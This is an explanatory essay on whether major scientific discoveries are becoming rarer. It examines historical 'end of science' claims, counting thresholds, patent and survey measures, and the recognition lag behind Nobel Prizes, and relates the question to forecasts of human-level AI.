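# Is the stock of big scientific insights running out? The evidence on declining discovery and its use in AI timeline arguments

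## What it would mean for big insights to run out

Many scientists, economists and science writers believe that major scientific discoveries are becoming rarer or more expensive to make. Their usual explanation is that there are only so many big insights to find, and researchers have already found the easy ones. A big insight is a discovery or idea whose importance passes some stated threshold. Natural selection and quantum mechanics would pass almost any threshold. The idea that big insights can run out dates back at least to the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who remarked that nobody can establish the system of the world twice. The economics writer Noah Smith repeats the remark in Noahpinion's *A golden age of science is coming* and recalls that only a few years earlier, many very smart people thought science was in terminal decline.

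Whether big insights are running out matters for forecasts of human-level AI, meaning AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work people can. Someone who thinks human-level AI depends on insights nobody has had yet, and that such insights are running out, has a reason to expect a long wait. Smith reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, because he expects AI systems to join the search for insights as researchers.

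### Earlier announcements that science was nearly complete

Lord Kelvin did not declare in 1900 that physics had nothing new to discover, although popular accounts say he did. Montambaux (2026), in *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud*, found that the lecture usually cited for this claim describes two unsolved problems, whose solutions turned out to require special relativity and quantum mechanics. As early as 1871, James Clerk Maxwell rejected the opinion that only further decimal places remained to be measured, arguing that careful measurement had repeatedly opened new fields.

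Albert Michelson, the American physicist whose experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, came closer to the legend. In *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, an address at the University of Chicago on 2 July 1894, he said it seemed probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have now been firmly established". He qualified this by saying that it is never safe to rule out new marvels, and he credited the famous line about looking for future truths in the sixth decimal place to an unnamed "eminent physicist". Montambaux reads the speech as a plea for precise measurement. That reading fits the 1894 text, but it is harder to apply to a 1903 book in which Michelson wrote that "the more important fundamental laws and facts of physical science have all been discovered" and called the chance that they would ever be supplanted exceedingly remote.

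By then physicists had already found radioactivity (1896) and the electron (1897), and Max Planck had introduced the quantum (1900). Albert Einstein published special relativity and his theory of light quanta in 1905. Michelson was right, though, that discoveries would come from more precise measurement, and a small discrepancy led physicists to overthrow principles he thought secure. In 1900 experimenters in Berlin measured the radiation of hot bodies more precisely than before and found that the accepted formula failed at low frequencies. Planck had a better formula within two weeks of hearing this. To derive it, he had to assume that matter and radiation exchange energy in discrete amounts.

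Gunther Stent, a molecular biologist in the group that studied heredity in bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), announced the end of his own field. In *Waiting for the Paradox*, Stent (1966) wrote that by 1961 biologists more or less understood how the DNA of these viruses copies itself and directs the making of proteins, and "what remained was merely to iron out the details". His book *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) extended the diagnosis to progress in general. According to Dickerson and Delbruck, two Caltech professors who reviewed the book side by side, Stent argued that chemistry and biology had no deep problems left, or soon would have none. He thought physics had no natural end, but that cost and feasibility would halt it in practice. He also expected prosperity to weaken people's will to pursue further progress.

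Dickerson objected that Stent used opposite reasons to reach the same conclusion. Stent called chemistry and biology dead ends because their subject matter is finite, and physics a dead end because its subject matter is infinite. Dickerson also imagined a Neolithic farmer who defines progress as the taming of new species. After rapid early successes with grasses, goats and cattle, this farmer would have to conclude that progress had stopped, even though writing, metallurgy and cities were still to come.

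Biology after Stent fits that warning fairly well. In 1970 researchers found an enzyme that copies RNA back into DNA, and in 1977 they found that the genes of higher organisms come in separated pieces. Sydney Brenner, another founder of molecular biology, said in a 1994 interview for Web of Stories that he still thought his generation had solved the problems of the 1960s in outline. But he added that routine work raises important new problems that nobody foresees, and that by his count people had declared DNA replication solved at least ten times. On this account, Stent was right about the problems he listed but wrong to treat the list as complete.

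Stent's writing alarmed John Horgan, a staff writer at *Scientific American*, according to Salon's 1996 review of Horgan's book *The End of Science*. Horgan worded his claim more carefully than his title. In a passage quoted by The Wilson Quarterly, he asked readers to accept "the possibility—even the probability" that the great era of discovery is over, and he limited the claim to pure science, the effort to understand the universe and our place in it. His core argument, in *Is Science a Victim of its own Success?*, is that the present account of the cosmos and of life is true, so nobody will replace it, and that physical, cognitive, social and economic limits on research leave little room for additions on the same scale.

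He also answered the critics who brought up the 1890s. He argued that physicists were still debating whether atoms exist, so they can hardly have thought their work was finished, and that a century of rapid discovery may be a fluke that doesn't guarantee another. The second reply has some force, but if the supply of great discoveries is finite, people may well announce its end too early several times before someone announces it correctly.

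Two years after the book appeared, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and in 2012 physicists detected the Higgs boson. In *Was I Wrong about "The End of Science"?* (2015), Horgan retracted nothing, though he allowed that cosmic acceleration came closest to a counterexample. He was looking for discoveries on the level of heliocentrism, evolution, quantum mechanics, relativity or the big bang. With a standard that high, a few decades without a success are weak evidence that big insights are running out. Interviewed for Flux's *Uncertainty makes science powerful* (2026), he said that if anything he had not been pessimistic enough, though he named some grounds for hope.

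### Four quantities in one claim

Horgan has written that the era of great discoveries is over, that further research will bring diminishing returns and no more revolutions, and, in Horgan, in *Huge Study Confirms Science Ending! (Sort Of)*|his comments on a later study, that there are only so many truths to uncover. These statements concern different things, which the phrase "running out" blends together:

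- The rate of discovery: the number of big insights that researchers make per year or per decade.
- Research productivity: progress per unit of research effort, for instance big insights per decade for every 100,000 researchers.
- The stock of insights: the big insights that nobody has yet found, in one field or in science as a whole.
- The size of insights: how much each one explains or makes possible.

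Simple arithmetic links rate and productivity:

rate of discovery = number of researchers × research productivity

Suppose a world starts with 100,000 researchers, their number doubles every 15 years, and they make ten big insights per decade throughout.

| Year | Researchers | Big insights per decade | Big insights per decade per 100,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 15 | 200,000 | 10 | 5 |
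| 30 | 400,000 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 800,000 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 60 | 1,600,000 | 10 | 0.625 |

The rate of big insights stays flat while productivity halves every 15 years, so an insight that took about 100,000 researcher-years at the start takes 1.6 million at the end. Someone who looked only at the third column would see no problem, even though the fourth column on its own looks like a collapse.

The table doesn't show how many insights are left. Over the 60 years, the researchers find 60. The original stock could have been 70, leaving ten, enough for one more decade at this pace, or it could have been 70,000, leaving nearly all of them. The table could be the same in either case, because productivity can fall for reasons other than depletion, such as newcomers duplicating one another's work. The stock may not even be fixed, if Brenner is right that solving one problem reveals others.

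The table doesn't show the size of the insights either. Ten insights per decade could mean ten theories as broad as evolution in one period and ten much narrower results in another, as long as all of them pass the threshold. The rate can also fall while productivity holds steady. If a government halves the number of researchers in a thriving field, the field will, other things equal, make half as many discoveries per decade.

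Some observers think the real world resembles the example. In 2018 the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen used a survey of scientists' opinions to argue that the most important breakthroughs were arriving at a near-constant rate while spending and staff had grown enormously. Horgan quotes them in Scientific American's *Facing the End of Science* and treats their article as a contribution to the debate over the end of science. But Collison and Nielsen inferred a fall in productivity per person and per dollar, which leaves open whether the stock of big insights is running out.

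### The growth of science

The example assumes a workforce that doubles every 15 years because science grew at roughly that pace for centuries. Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, did much to establish this. His *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965) reported that the scientific literature and the number of scientists had both doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, a little less than a millionfold increase over nearly 300 years, or just under twenty doublings. He explained the growth as the result of new science building on old. The average paper was cited about once a year, and each new paper cited about twelve others, so every twelve existing papers led to about one new paper a year, a growth rate of some 8 per cent.

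When science grows this fast, most of the scientists in history are alive at any given moment. If the number of people who have ever become scientists doubles every 15 years, only one-eighth of them started more than 45 years ago. If scientists live about 45 years after starting out, the other seven-eighths are still alive. Price put the share at 80 to 90 per cent in a 1963 book quoted by Today in Science History, and Wang and Barabási (2021) give the same range for the present in *Big Science*.

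The same calculation shows why rate and productivity are likely to diverge. If productivity had stayed constant through this growth, the rate of discovery would also have doubled every 15 years, and about seven-eighths of all big insights would date from the past 45 years. Few lists of great discoveries are so heavily weighted toward recent decades. If the rate has only held steady, productivity must have fallen a long way.

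Price saw a smaller gap. According to The New York Review of Books, he estimated that very good scientific work doubled only every 20 years. Over 60 years, very good work would grow eightfold while science as a whole grew sixteenfold, so the rate of very good work would rise even as productivity halved. He also conjectured that the stature of a field grows with the logarithm of its size, so that each doubling of the workforce adds the same amount. If big insights accumulate this way, an exponentially growing workforce would normally produce them at a constant rate, so a constant rate would not be a sign that they will soon run out.

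Exponential growth cannot continue forever. Price believed that the richest countries had begun to fall behind the old trend around 1950 and that the free growth of their science would break down within 30 to 45 years. In *The Big Crunch*, the physicist Goodstein (1994) argued that the expansion had ended by about 1970. Baker and Powell (2024) consider Price's forecast a failure, citing the continued spread of research around the world. But Price had expected developing countries to keep the world total doubling even as the leaders slowed. The dispute matters because a growing workforce may be all that keeps the rate of discovery from falling. In the example, if hiring stopped and productivity kept halving, ten insights per decade would fall to five within 15 years, however many were left to find.

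### What researchers measure instead

Counting big insights requires judging which insights are important, so most studies use substitutes such as citations. A citation is a reference in one paper to an earlier one, and researchers treat the number of citations a paper receives as a rough sign of its influence. A patent is a temporary legal right to stop others from using an invention, which a government grants in return for a public description of it. Patents also cite earlier patents, so researchers can analyse them in much the same way.

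Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain, and economists often use it as a proxy for technology. A standard formula for output is *Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)*, where *K* is capital, *L* is labour, *α* is capital's share of income and *A* is total factor productivity. If output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 3 per cent and labour by 1 per cent, and *α* is one-third, then capital accounts for 1 point of the growth and labour for about 0.67. The remaining 1.33 points are growth in *A*. This remainder also includes measurement error and the effects of changes in management and regulation, so it is far from a direct measure of scientific insight. Nicholas Bloom and other economists nevertheless compare this growth with the number of researchers to estimate research productivity.

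### From scarce insights to distant AI

People who base AI forecasts on the state of science seldom write out their argument. In its simplest form, it has four premises, and the first step in testing it is to ask how many insights human-level AI still requires.

1. Human-level AI requires several big insights that nobody has yet had.
2. Big insights are running out, so each new one takes longer to arrive than the last.
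3. AI research follows the same trend as the rest of science.
4. Nothing will speed up the search enough to offset that trend.
5. Therefore, human-level AI is far off.

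## What counts as a big insight, and how to count them

We need a way to count big insights to tell whether they are running out, and every count depends on how important a discovery must be to qualify. The MIT Press Reader's *The Breakthrough Problem* describes two views of medical research since Louis Pasteur, who helped establish that microbes cause disease. One is that a general increase in new ideas began with Pasteur. The other is that ideas have multiplied but fewer of them are as significant as his. Both can be true, because the first view uses a lower threshold for importance than the second.

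### Why the threshold matters so much

Suppose historians could score every discovery for importance, with 1 for a minor but publishable result. The scores would probably have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large items account for much of the total. Citations look like this: most papers collect a handful and a few collect tens of thousands. A simple formula for such a distribution is

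number of discoveries that score at least *x* = *N* / *x^α*

where *N* is the number of all discoveries and *α* sets how quickly they thin out toward the top. With 10,000 discoveries and an *α* of 2, 100 of them score 10 or more. If the historians lower their threshold from 10 to 8, they count 156. Judges whose standards rise by a quarter from one period to the next will therefore find 36 per cent fewer big insights, even if science has not changed at all. The formula also offers no natural place to draw the line, since raising the threshold from 80 to 100 removes the same 36 per cent.

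The choice of threshold can determine whether discovery appears to be speeding up or slowing down. In this invented example, scientists make 1,000 discoveries in an earlier period, with an *α* of 1, and 10,000 in a later period of the same length, with an *α* of 2.

| Threshold | Big insights, earlier period | Big insights, later period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 25 |

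A historian will report that the rate of discovery doubled if they set the threshold at 5, but that it halved if they set it at 20.

Some methods pick a fixed number of winners instead of scoring each discovery's importance. Alfred Nobel's will gives the physics prize to whoever made the "most important discovery or invention" in the field (quoted in Larsson and Balatsky, *Paul Dirac and the Nobel Prize in Physics*, 2019). This ranks candidates against one another but sets no minimum standard. A year's prize can honour at most two discoveries (*The Nobel Prize delay*, 2014), so a century of physics prizes can honour no more than 200, however many deserved it. A list of the ten greatest discoveries of each decade has the same defect. A list of the hundred greatest of all time can show how they are distributed across periods, but the distribution would look the same if every period had produced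 twice as many.

Taking a fixed share causes a different problem, because the count then depends on how many papers are published. If a big insight is any paper among the most-cited 1 per cent of its year, a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year has ten big insights and a field that publishes 100,000 has a thousand. In *Science is getting harder*, the economist Matt Clancy describes one way around this. He reports that Johan Chu and James Evans measured the chance that a new paper would ever join the most-cited 0.1 per cent in its field, and found that this chance shrinks as fields grow. Clancy takes this as a sign that big discoveries have become harder to make, but allows that large fields may just settle on a canon of older papers that everyone cites.

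### Historians' lists

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner counted 7,198 events since the mid-fifteenth century from a chronicle of science and technology by Bryan Bunch and Alexander Hellemans, and divided each year's count by world population. The rate per head rose until the nineteenth century and fell through the twentieth. Its ten-year average was highest around 1845, and the smooth curve Huebner fitted to the data peaks in 1873.

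Huebner acknowledges that people made more innovations in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. But world population grew from 1,625 million in 1900 to 6,120 million in 2000, so the yearly number of innovations would have had to rise almost fourfold to keep the rate per head steady. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, object that population growth should not make progress look less impressive, because each advance now reaches more people. They have a fair point about the benefits of science, but they don't answer Huebner's claim that the average person finds it harder to produce something new.

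World population is a poor measure of research effort. Huebner conceded that much of its growth took place in poor countries that contributed little to technology, so he also divided the number of US patents granted to US residents by the US population. This rate peaked in 1916 and then declined overall, though it turned upward in the 1990s. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes that changes in patent law make the comparison doubtful. Dividing by the number of researchers would come closer to measuring research productivity. It would also make the decline steeper, because the number of researchers has grown much faster than the population.

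Huebner also estimated how much technology remained to be found. He assumed that innovation per head follows a modified bell curve, rising as people build on earlier technologies and falling as they approach the limit of what is economically feasible. Multiplying the fitted curve by population and adding up all the years gives the total number of innovations that people will ever make. By this calculation, the world had reached 85 per cent of that total in 2004 and would reach 90 per cent in 2018 and 95 per cent in 2038. Huebner also projected that in 2024 the rate would fall below three important events a year per billion people, the highest rate reached in the Dark Ages. With eight billion people, that means fewer than 24 events a year worldwide.

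Fitting a bell curve guarantees a finite stock of innovations, because the area under the curve is always finite. The data determine only how large the stock is and when it runs low. Huebner compared the bell curve with an exponential rise and found that the bell curve fits better, but this is evidence only against endless acceleration. It doesn't rule out innovation per head falling for a century and then levelling off, in which case people could go on innovating indefinitely. He also said that the limit might lie in the human brain, in which case inventions such as artificial intelligence could raise the rate again.

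The futurist John Smart offered another explanation in a review excerpted in MetaFilter's *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005). As technology satisfies more of people's needs, they may care less about developing it further and turn toward personal growth. Human innovation would then level off as incomes rise, even without a shortage of ideas. *A dark age of Innovation?* (Nova, 2005) places the Swiss physicist Theodore Modis between Huebner and those who, like Smart, expected machines to bring a sudden acceleration. Modis agreed that exponential change cannot last, but expected a long, slow decline that mirrors technology's climb.

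*Discussion of Huebner Article* (Modis, 2005) considers the share of the world's people who produce innovations. If that share fell, innovations per person would fall too, even if each innovator found new ideas as easily as before. According to Price's figures, however, the number of professional scientists grew much faster than world population, so their share rose.

None of these replies addresses the threshold for inclusion. Bunch and Hellemans included 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. Huebner argued, correctly, that deleting such minor items would only steepen the decline. But the entries suggest that Bunch and Hellemans lowered their standard for recent decades, and nobody knows what standard they applied to the 1640s. They may also have left out recent work whose importance was not yet clear.

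Other lists agree with Bunch and Hellemans's. Cowen and Southwood report a correlation of 0.85 between Huebner's index and one drawn from Isaac Asimov's biographical encyclopaedia of 1,510 scientists, and the Adam Smith Institute reports 0.865 with figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*. So their choices were probably not eccentric, although historians who rely on the same earlier histories tend to share the same blind spots.

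### Asking scientists to compare discoveries

Collison and Nielsen asked working scientists to judge the importance of discoveries. In their 2018 survey, they showed physicists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries and asked which had contributed more to scientific understanding. One sample question compared the discovery of the neutron with that of the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*, 93 physicists from leading departments judged 1,370 pairs. Collison and Nielsen dated each discovery by the year it was made, not the year of the prize. For each decade, they then calculated how often physicists would prefer one of its discoveries to one from another decade.

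The physicists preferred discoveries from the 1910s through the 1930s, when researchers worked out quantum mechanics. The first decade of the century did badly, partly because the Nobel committee was still deciding what the prize was for and awarded it for a better way of lighting lighthouses. UnHerd (2018) describes a second good spell in the 1960s, followed by a decline. Clancy reports that chemists and medical researchers, by contrast, rated discoveries in their own fields from the second half of the century above those from the first, with no obvious trend within the second half. The comparison stops at the end of the 1980s because, by 2018, only three physics discoveries made since 1990 had won the prize.

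The survey measures the relative quality of prizewinning discoveries, which isn't enough to work out how many big insights scientists made. Every vote for one decade is a vote against another, so the scores average 50 per cent however much science advanced over the century. The votes also don't record the size of the difference, since a discovery wins one vote whether it seems slightly better than its rival or a hundred times more important.

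Clancy nevertheless finds evidence of growing difficulty in the flat ratings for chemistry and medicine. The number of scientists rose substantially between 1950 and 1980, so the committees had more candidate discoveries to choose from, and the best of them should have been better. With the heavy-tailed formula above and an *α* of 2, the best of four times as many candidates is typically about twice as important. If the winners only matched their predecessors, the typical candidate must have been about half as important as before. This argument is sound if the committees choose the best work. Even then, the cause could be weaker scientists rather than harder problems, since a profession that expands fourfold may recruit people with less chance of making a great discovery.

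The Wolf Report's blog post *Is science stagnant, a rant* makes some reasonable objections to the sample. By its account, Collison and Nielsen approached about 1,000 physicists, sent 20 pairs to each of the 93 who took part, and received no judgement when a physicist did not know one of the discoveries. By these figures, the physicists skipped 490 of 1,860 pairs, or about a quarter. If the obscure discoveries came mostly from particular decades, the skipping made those decades look better than they were. The low response rate would distort the result only if admirers of early quantum physics were more willing to answer. Sample size is a smaller worry. The 1,370 judged pairs give each of the nine decades about 300 appearances, which would fix its score to within roughly 6 percentage points if the votes were independent, precise enough to detect a golden age but not a slight decline.

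The prizes also cover only part of science. Ioannidis, Cristea and Boyack placed the key publications of laureates from 1995 to 2017 on a map of 63 million scientific publications and found these key publications in a few narrow regions. In *The “Missing Nobels”*, Agarwal, Angeli and Gaule (2026) screened about 2,700 international prizes and concluded that recognition has not kept pace with modern discovery and is uneven across fields. Half of the 99 most prestigious prizes they identified were established after 1980.

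A golden age in a field without a Nobel Prize would hardly show up in the survey. Collison and Nielsen thought that any slowdown might come from science staying too focused on established fields. If they are right, a survey of three established fields is likely to exaggerate the slowdown.

### Finding breakthroughs in the text of patents

Citation counts are misleading for old patents, because US patents did not list citations consistently until 1947. By March 2018, Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 telephone patent had received ten citations. A patent issued in 2002 to a five-year-old for a method of swinging on a swing had eleven, including some from patents on DNA-binding proteins. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares the wording of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010 to find those that differ from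 earlier patents but resemble later ones.

Their method gives each pair of patents a similarity score between 0 (no words in common) and 1 (the same words in the same proportions). A word counts for more if few patents had used it before the earlier of the two. Nikola Tesla's 1888 patent for a motor was among the first to use the phrase "alternating current", so a 1990 General Motors patent that repeats the phrase scores as similar to Tesla's, even though the phrase had become commonplace by then. The importance of a patent is

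importance = total similarity to patents of the next 10 years ÷ total similarity to patents of the previous 5 years

For example, if a patent's similarities to later patents add up to 400 and its similarities to earlier ones add up to 100, its importance is 4. A patent in the middle of an established line of work might have totals of 400 for both, and so an importance of 1.

Kelly and colleagues then subtracted the average importance of all patents issued in the same year, to remove the effects of changing language and poor scans of old documents. They called the top 10 per cent of all the adjusted scores breakthroughs, and divided the number in each year by the US population. The result has three waves:

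- 1870 to 1880, with the telephone, electric lighting and improvements to railways.
- 1920 to 1935, with plastics and other chemicals.
- 1985 onward, with computing, genetics and telecommunications.

The third wave conflicts with Huebner's picture of a long decline, although both counts divide by population. It is also the least certain of the three waves. Subtracting the yearly average removes any general rise or fall in the importance of patents. If the spread of scores around the average never changed, about 10 per cent of each year's patents would qualify, and the index would follow the number of patents per head. Patents per head were roughly flat from 1870 to 1930, so the volume of patents alone can't explain the first two waves. But they rose sharply after 1980, when the third wave began. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that patents in a field such as software may look influential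 merely because people have started to patent more there.

An earlier version of the index, which counted only the top 5 per cent of patents, had quite a different shape. Cowen and Southwood describe it as far higher in the 1850s and 1860s than at any time since, with a steep fall in the 1990s. The threshold may not be the only change between the versions, but readers would have concluded from the earlier one that breakthroughs were becoming rarer, and from the later one that a boom was under way.

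The method works moderately well for identifying important individual inventions. Kelly and colleagues tested it on about 250 historically significant patents, which ranked on average above 74 per cent of all patents by importance and above 54 per cent by citations. After they removed yearly averages, the figures were 78 and 75 per cent, so most of the advantage over citations comes from comparing patents across eras. The method placed pasteurisation and Morse code in the bottom 20 per cent, and it may also undervalue inventions that took more than a decade to have an effect.

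Patents leave out most pure science, too. The science writer Philip Ball remarks in The New World that the proof of the Big Bang and the discoveries of dark energy and the Higgs boson hardly affected economic growth. Nobody could have patented them, either. The index therefore has little bearing on whether Horgan is right about the great discoveries of pure science. Researchers who want to cover papers as well often use the CD index, which measures whether later works cite a paper or patent without citing its references. They found a decline with it, but a follow-up paper in *Nature* disputes that finding, according to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn’t slowing after all*.

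### Hard cases

Even when people agree on a threshold, they can disagree about what counts as one insight. The writer Matt Ridley argues in Econlib's *Ridley Replies* (2012) that most innovation consists of tiny cumulative improvements, which academics overlook because they think in terms of big ideas. A hundred successive improvements of 1 per cent make a machine 2.7 times as efficient. If a big insight must bring an improvement of at least 50 per cent, a single change with the same total effect counts as one insight, while the hundred small improvements count as none.

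One could count the steps as a single insight once their combined effect passes the threshold, but that insight would have no clear date or author. In the five years after Elias Howe patented the sewing machine in 1846, for instance, inventors filed 16 closely similar patents, all for improvements. Counting big insights suits fields with high lumpiness, where progress comes mostly from a few large advances. If a field shifts from large advances to small steps, its count will fall even if its progress doesn't slow.

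Simultaneous discovery raises the opposite difficulty. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, so a count of insights should include it once, but a study of research productivity has to include the effort of both men. Patents make this harder, because one invention can produce many of them. Kelly and colleagues list 13 for the telephone and place most telephone patents in the top 1 per cent. With products, even the insight itself may be unclear. The World Economic Forum (2019) points out that the LG Prada, which looked much like the iPhone, came out shortly before it, and that success usually depends more on execution than on the idea. Someone counting effects on the industry would therefore choose the iPhone, even though the idea of a touchscreen phone came earlier.

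A new instrument can make many discoveries possible even if it explains nothing by itself. The patents for PCR, a quick and cheap way to copy stretches of DNA, rank in the top 1 per cent on Kelly and colleagues' measure, and PCR seems to qualify as a big insight. But if we credit it with every finding that depended on it, and then count those findings as well, we count the same importance twice. It is safer to credit the instrument with what it allowed people to observe and each later discovery with what it explained.

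Negative results count as big insights if they rule out something that scientists had good reason to believe. The best-known example is Michelson's failure to detect motion through the ether. Most failed searches matter less because they rule out possibilities that nobody was relying on. Even Michelson's result looked more like a puzzle than a discovery until special relativity made the ether unnecessary. His 1907 Nobel Prize was for his optical instruments and precise measurements, so a count of prizewinning discoveries would include Michelson but could easily miss his most important result.

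Some ideas become important only in combination with others. Leonardo da Vinci drew a flying machine in 1485, which, as Cowen and Southwood note, had essentially no effect on society. Powered flight needed light engines as well as better wings. Suppose two ideas are worth nothing apart and 100 together. Removing either one loses the full 100, so each appears to be worth 100 and the two together 200. The simplest remedy is to count the combination once and date it to when someone made it work. But if a historian credits the older idea instead, a new invention can make that idea count as a big insight centuries later, which raises the count for a long-past decade.

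## Why recent insights are undercounted

Lists of big insights tend to thin out toward the present because it takes time for people to generally agree that a discovery was important. This delay, called the recognition lag, is why Collison and Nielsen ended their comparison of physics discoveries with the 1980s. At least some of the apparent shortage of recent insights comes from counting them too soon.

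Suppose scientists make exactly ten big discoveries in every decade. Ten years after a decade begins, their colleagues have recognised 20 per cent of its discoveries. After 20 years they have recognised 50 per cent, after 30 years 80 per cent, and after 40 years all of them. A historian who draws up a list at the start of 2020 gets this result:

| Decade | Big insights made | Share recognised by 2020 | Big insights on the list |
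|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| 1990s | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| 2000s | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 2010s | 10 | 20% | 2 |

The list shows an 80 per cent decline, although the rate of discovery never changed. If the historian updates it in 2030, the 1990s will have ten entries and the 2010s five, and the decline will seem to have started a decade later. If the start of a decline moves forward with every new edition, the decline is probably due to the lag.

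### Correcting the count

A historian who knows how quickly recognition normally comes can correct for it:

estimated number of insights = number recognised so far ÷ share normally recognised by that age

In the example, 8 ÷ 0.8, 5 ÷ 0.5 and 2 ÷ 0.2 all give ten. But the estimate for the latest decade is very imprecise. If each of its ten discoveries has a 20 per cent chance of early recognition, the list will contain one or three of them nearly half the time, and the corrected figure will be 5 or 15 instead of ten.

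More seriously, the historian has to take the normal shares from older decades. If recognition has since slowed, so that only one of ten recent insights is recognised in its first decade, the historian will divide one by 0.2, get five, and wrongly conclude that discovery has halved. Faster recognition can hide a real decline in the same way. If scientists make only five discoveries but recognise 40 per cent of them early, the list shows two and the corrected figure is still ten. The historian can't work out both the number of insights and the speed of recognition from the count of recognised insights alone. The new lag will become clear only after a few decades, when the correction is no longer needed.

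### The lengthening wait for a Nobel Prize

The lag before a Nobel Prize has changed a great deal. *The Nobel Prize delay*, by Santo Fortunato and five colleagues, compares prizes awarded before 1940 with those awarded after 1985:

| Field | Within 10 years of the discovery, before 1940 | Within 10 years, after 1985 | After more than 20 years, before 1940 | After more than 20 years, after 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
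| Physics | 61% | 15% | 11% | 60% |
| Chemistry | 48% | 18% | 15% | 52% |
| Medicine | 45% | 9% | 24% | 49% |

In fitted curves, the wait between a discovery and its Nobel Prize doubles about every 58 years in physics and every 87 years in chemistry and medicine. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* reports that the wait averaged 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine over the decade to 2023.

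Dividing a recent count of physics discoveries by the pre-1940 share of 0.61, instead of the newer share of 0.15, would give only about a quarter of the true number. Even the newer shares are not quite right for this correction, because they group prizes by award year. A proper correction would follow each decade's discoveries forward and include those that have not yet won a prize.

Fortunato and his colleagues first concluded that breakthroughs in fundamental science are becoming less frequent. In the Physics Today version, they more cautiously describe a possible decline, and only in physics. They reason that the growing number of scientists and their longer lives should affect all fields about equally, and so can't explain why the wait between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has grown faster in physics than in medicine.

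But physics may also differ in how long its theories take to test. The 2013 Nobel Prize for the Higgs boson came 49 years after the theory and one year after the particle's detection. The 2026 prize went to Francis Halzen for detecting high-energy neutrinos from space. It came 38 years after he sketched the detector in 1988 and 13 years after it first detected these particles in 2013 (Fattaruso, 2026, *Francis Halzen to receive 2026 Nobel Prize in Physics*).

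The wait could also lengthen because deserving discoveries are queuing up. Suppose physicists make three prizeworthy discoveries a year and the committee honours two, oldest first. The queue grows by one a year, so after 60 years it contains 60 discoveries and a new one will wait 30 years, even though the rate of discovery hasn't changed.

Fortunato and his colleagues doubt this explanation because some recent discoveries, including graphene and the accelerating expansion of the universe, won prizes quickly. This is weak evidence, since a committee can honour a few favourites quickly even when many other discoveries are waiting. They also argue that if breakthroughs were as common as ever, exceptional ones would be too, and the committee would probably honour those quickly. This is a better argument, but it assumes that physicists can recognise exceptional discoveries early.

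The committee's choices are also some evidence against a long queue. *Two Types of Natural Kind Discovery* (Schindler, 2025) found that the committee cited two separate achievements in only 18 of the 53 years of physics prizes from 1972 to 2024. Doing so more often would have cleared a backlog faster. However, no more than three people can share a prize, so an achievement with three co-discoverers leaves no room for a second one.

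The wait for prizes has also grown in computing, a field few people would call short of discoveries. *Turing Award elites revisited* (2021) reports that early winners of the field's highest prize received it less than 20 years after their first publication, and that the interval has since risen. Part of the rise was inevitable because the field was young and the first committees had no old discoveries to honour. On balance, the longer wait shows that recent counts need a large correction, but it isn't enough to determine whether breakthroughs have become rarer.

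### Old questions and new ones

Scientists recognise a discovery fastest when it settles a question they have already asked. Physicists had expected the Higgs boson for almost 50 years, so they knew what they had found. Mathematicians can also appreciate a proof of a famous conjecture immediately, as they did with recent proofs by AI systems.

Discoveries that raise a new question usually take longer to be recognized. In 1995 Michel Mayor and Didier Queloz found a planet as large as Jupiter orbiting very close to the star 51 Pegasi. The accepted theory of how planets form could not explain it, and many astronomers suspected that pulsations or spots on the star had produced the signal. Mayor and Queloz received the Nobel Prize in 2019.

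Schindler measured the difference for 33 prizewinning discoveries of new things or properties in physics. Of these, 14 confirmed a prediction and 19 came as a surprise. Counting from when physicists had both observed the phenomenon and understood it correctly, the median wait for a prize was 7 years for predicted discoveries and 15.5 years for surprising ones. There are exceptions, such as the discovery of superconductors that work at unusually high temperatures, which surprised physicists in 1986 and won the prize in 1987, before anyone could explain them properly.

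A recent list of big insights will therefore contain too many confirmed predictions and too few surprises. Schindler classifies 8 of the 14 such discoveries honoured since 2000 as predicted, compared with 6 of the 19 honoured earlier. Physics may really have shifted toward confirming old theories, as Horgan would expect. But at the median wait, a surprising discovery that physicists understood in 2010 would not win until the mid-2020s, so some surprising discoveries may not have won yet.

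### Papers ignored for decades

A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that attracts little attention for years and then becomes popular. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for them among 22 million papers. For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its best year, and measured how far it stayed below that line:

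*B* = sum, over all years up to the best one, of (citations on the line − actual citations) ÷ (actual citations, or 1 if there were none)

A paper that gets no citations for ten years and then ten in a single year has a *B* of 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. If it had collected two citations a year after its first year, *B* would be only 13.5, because early citations count heavily against it. A paper whose citations rise in a straight line has a *B* of 0. The highest values are in the thousands:

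| Paper | Published | Citations took off | *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphitic oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, on whether quantum mechanics is complete | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

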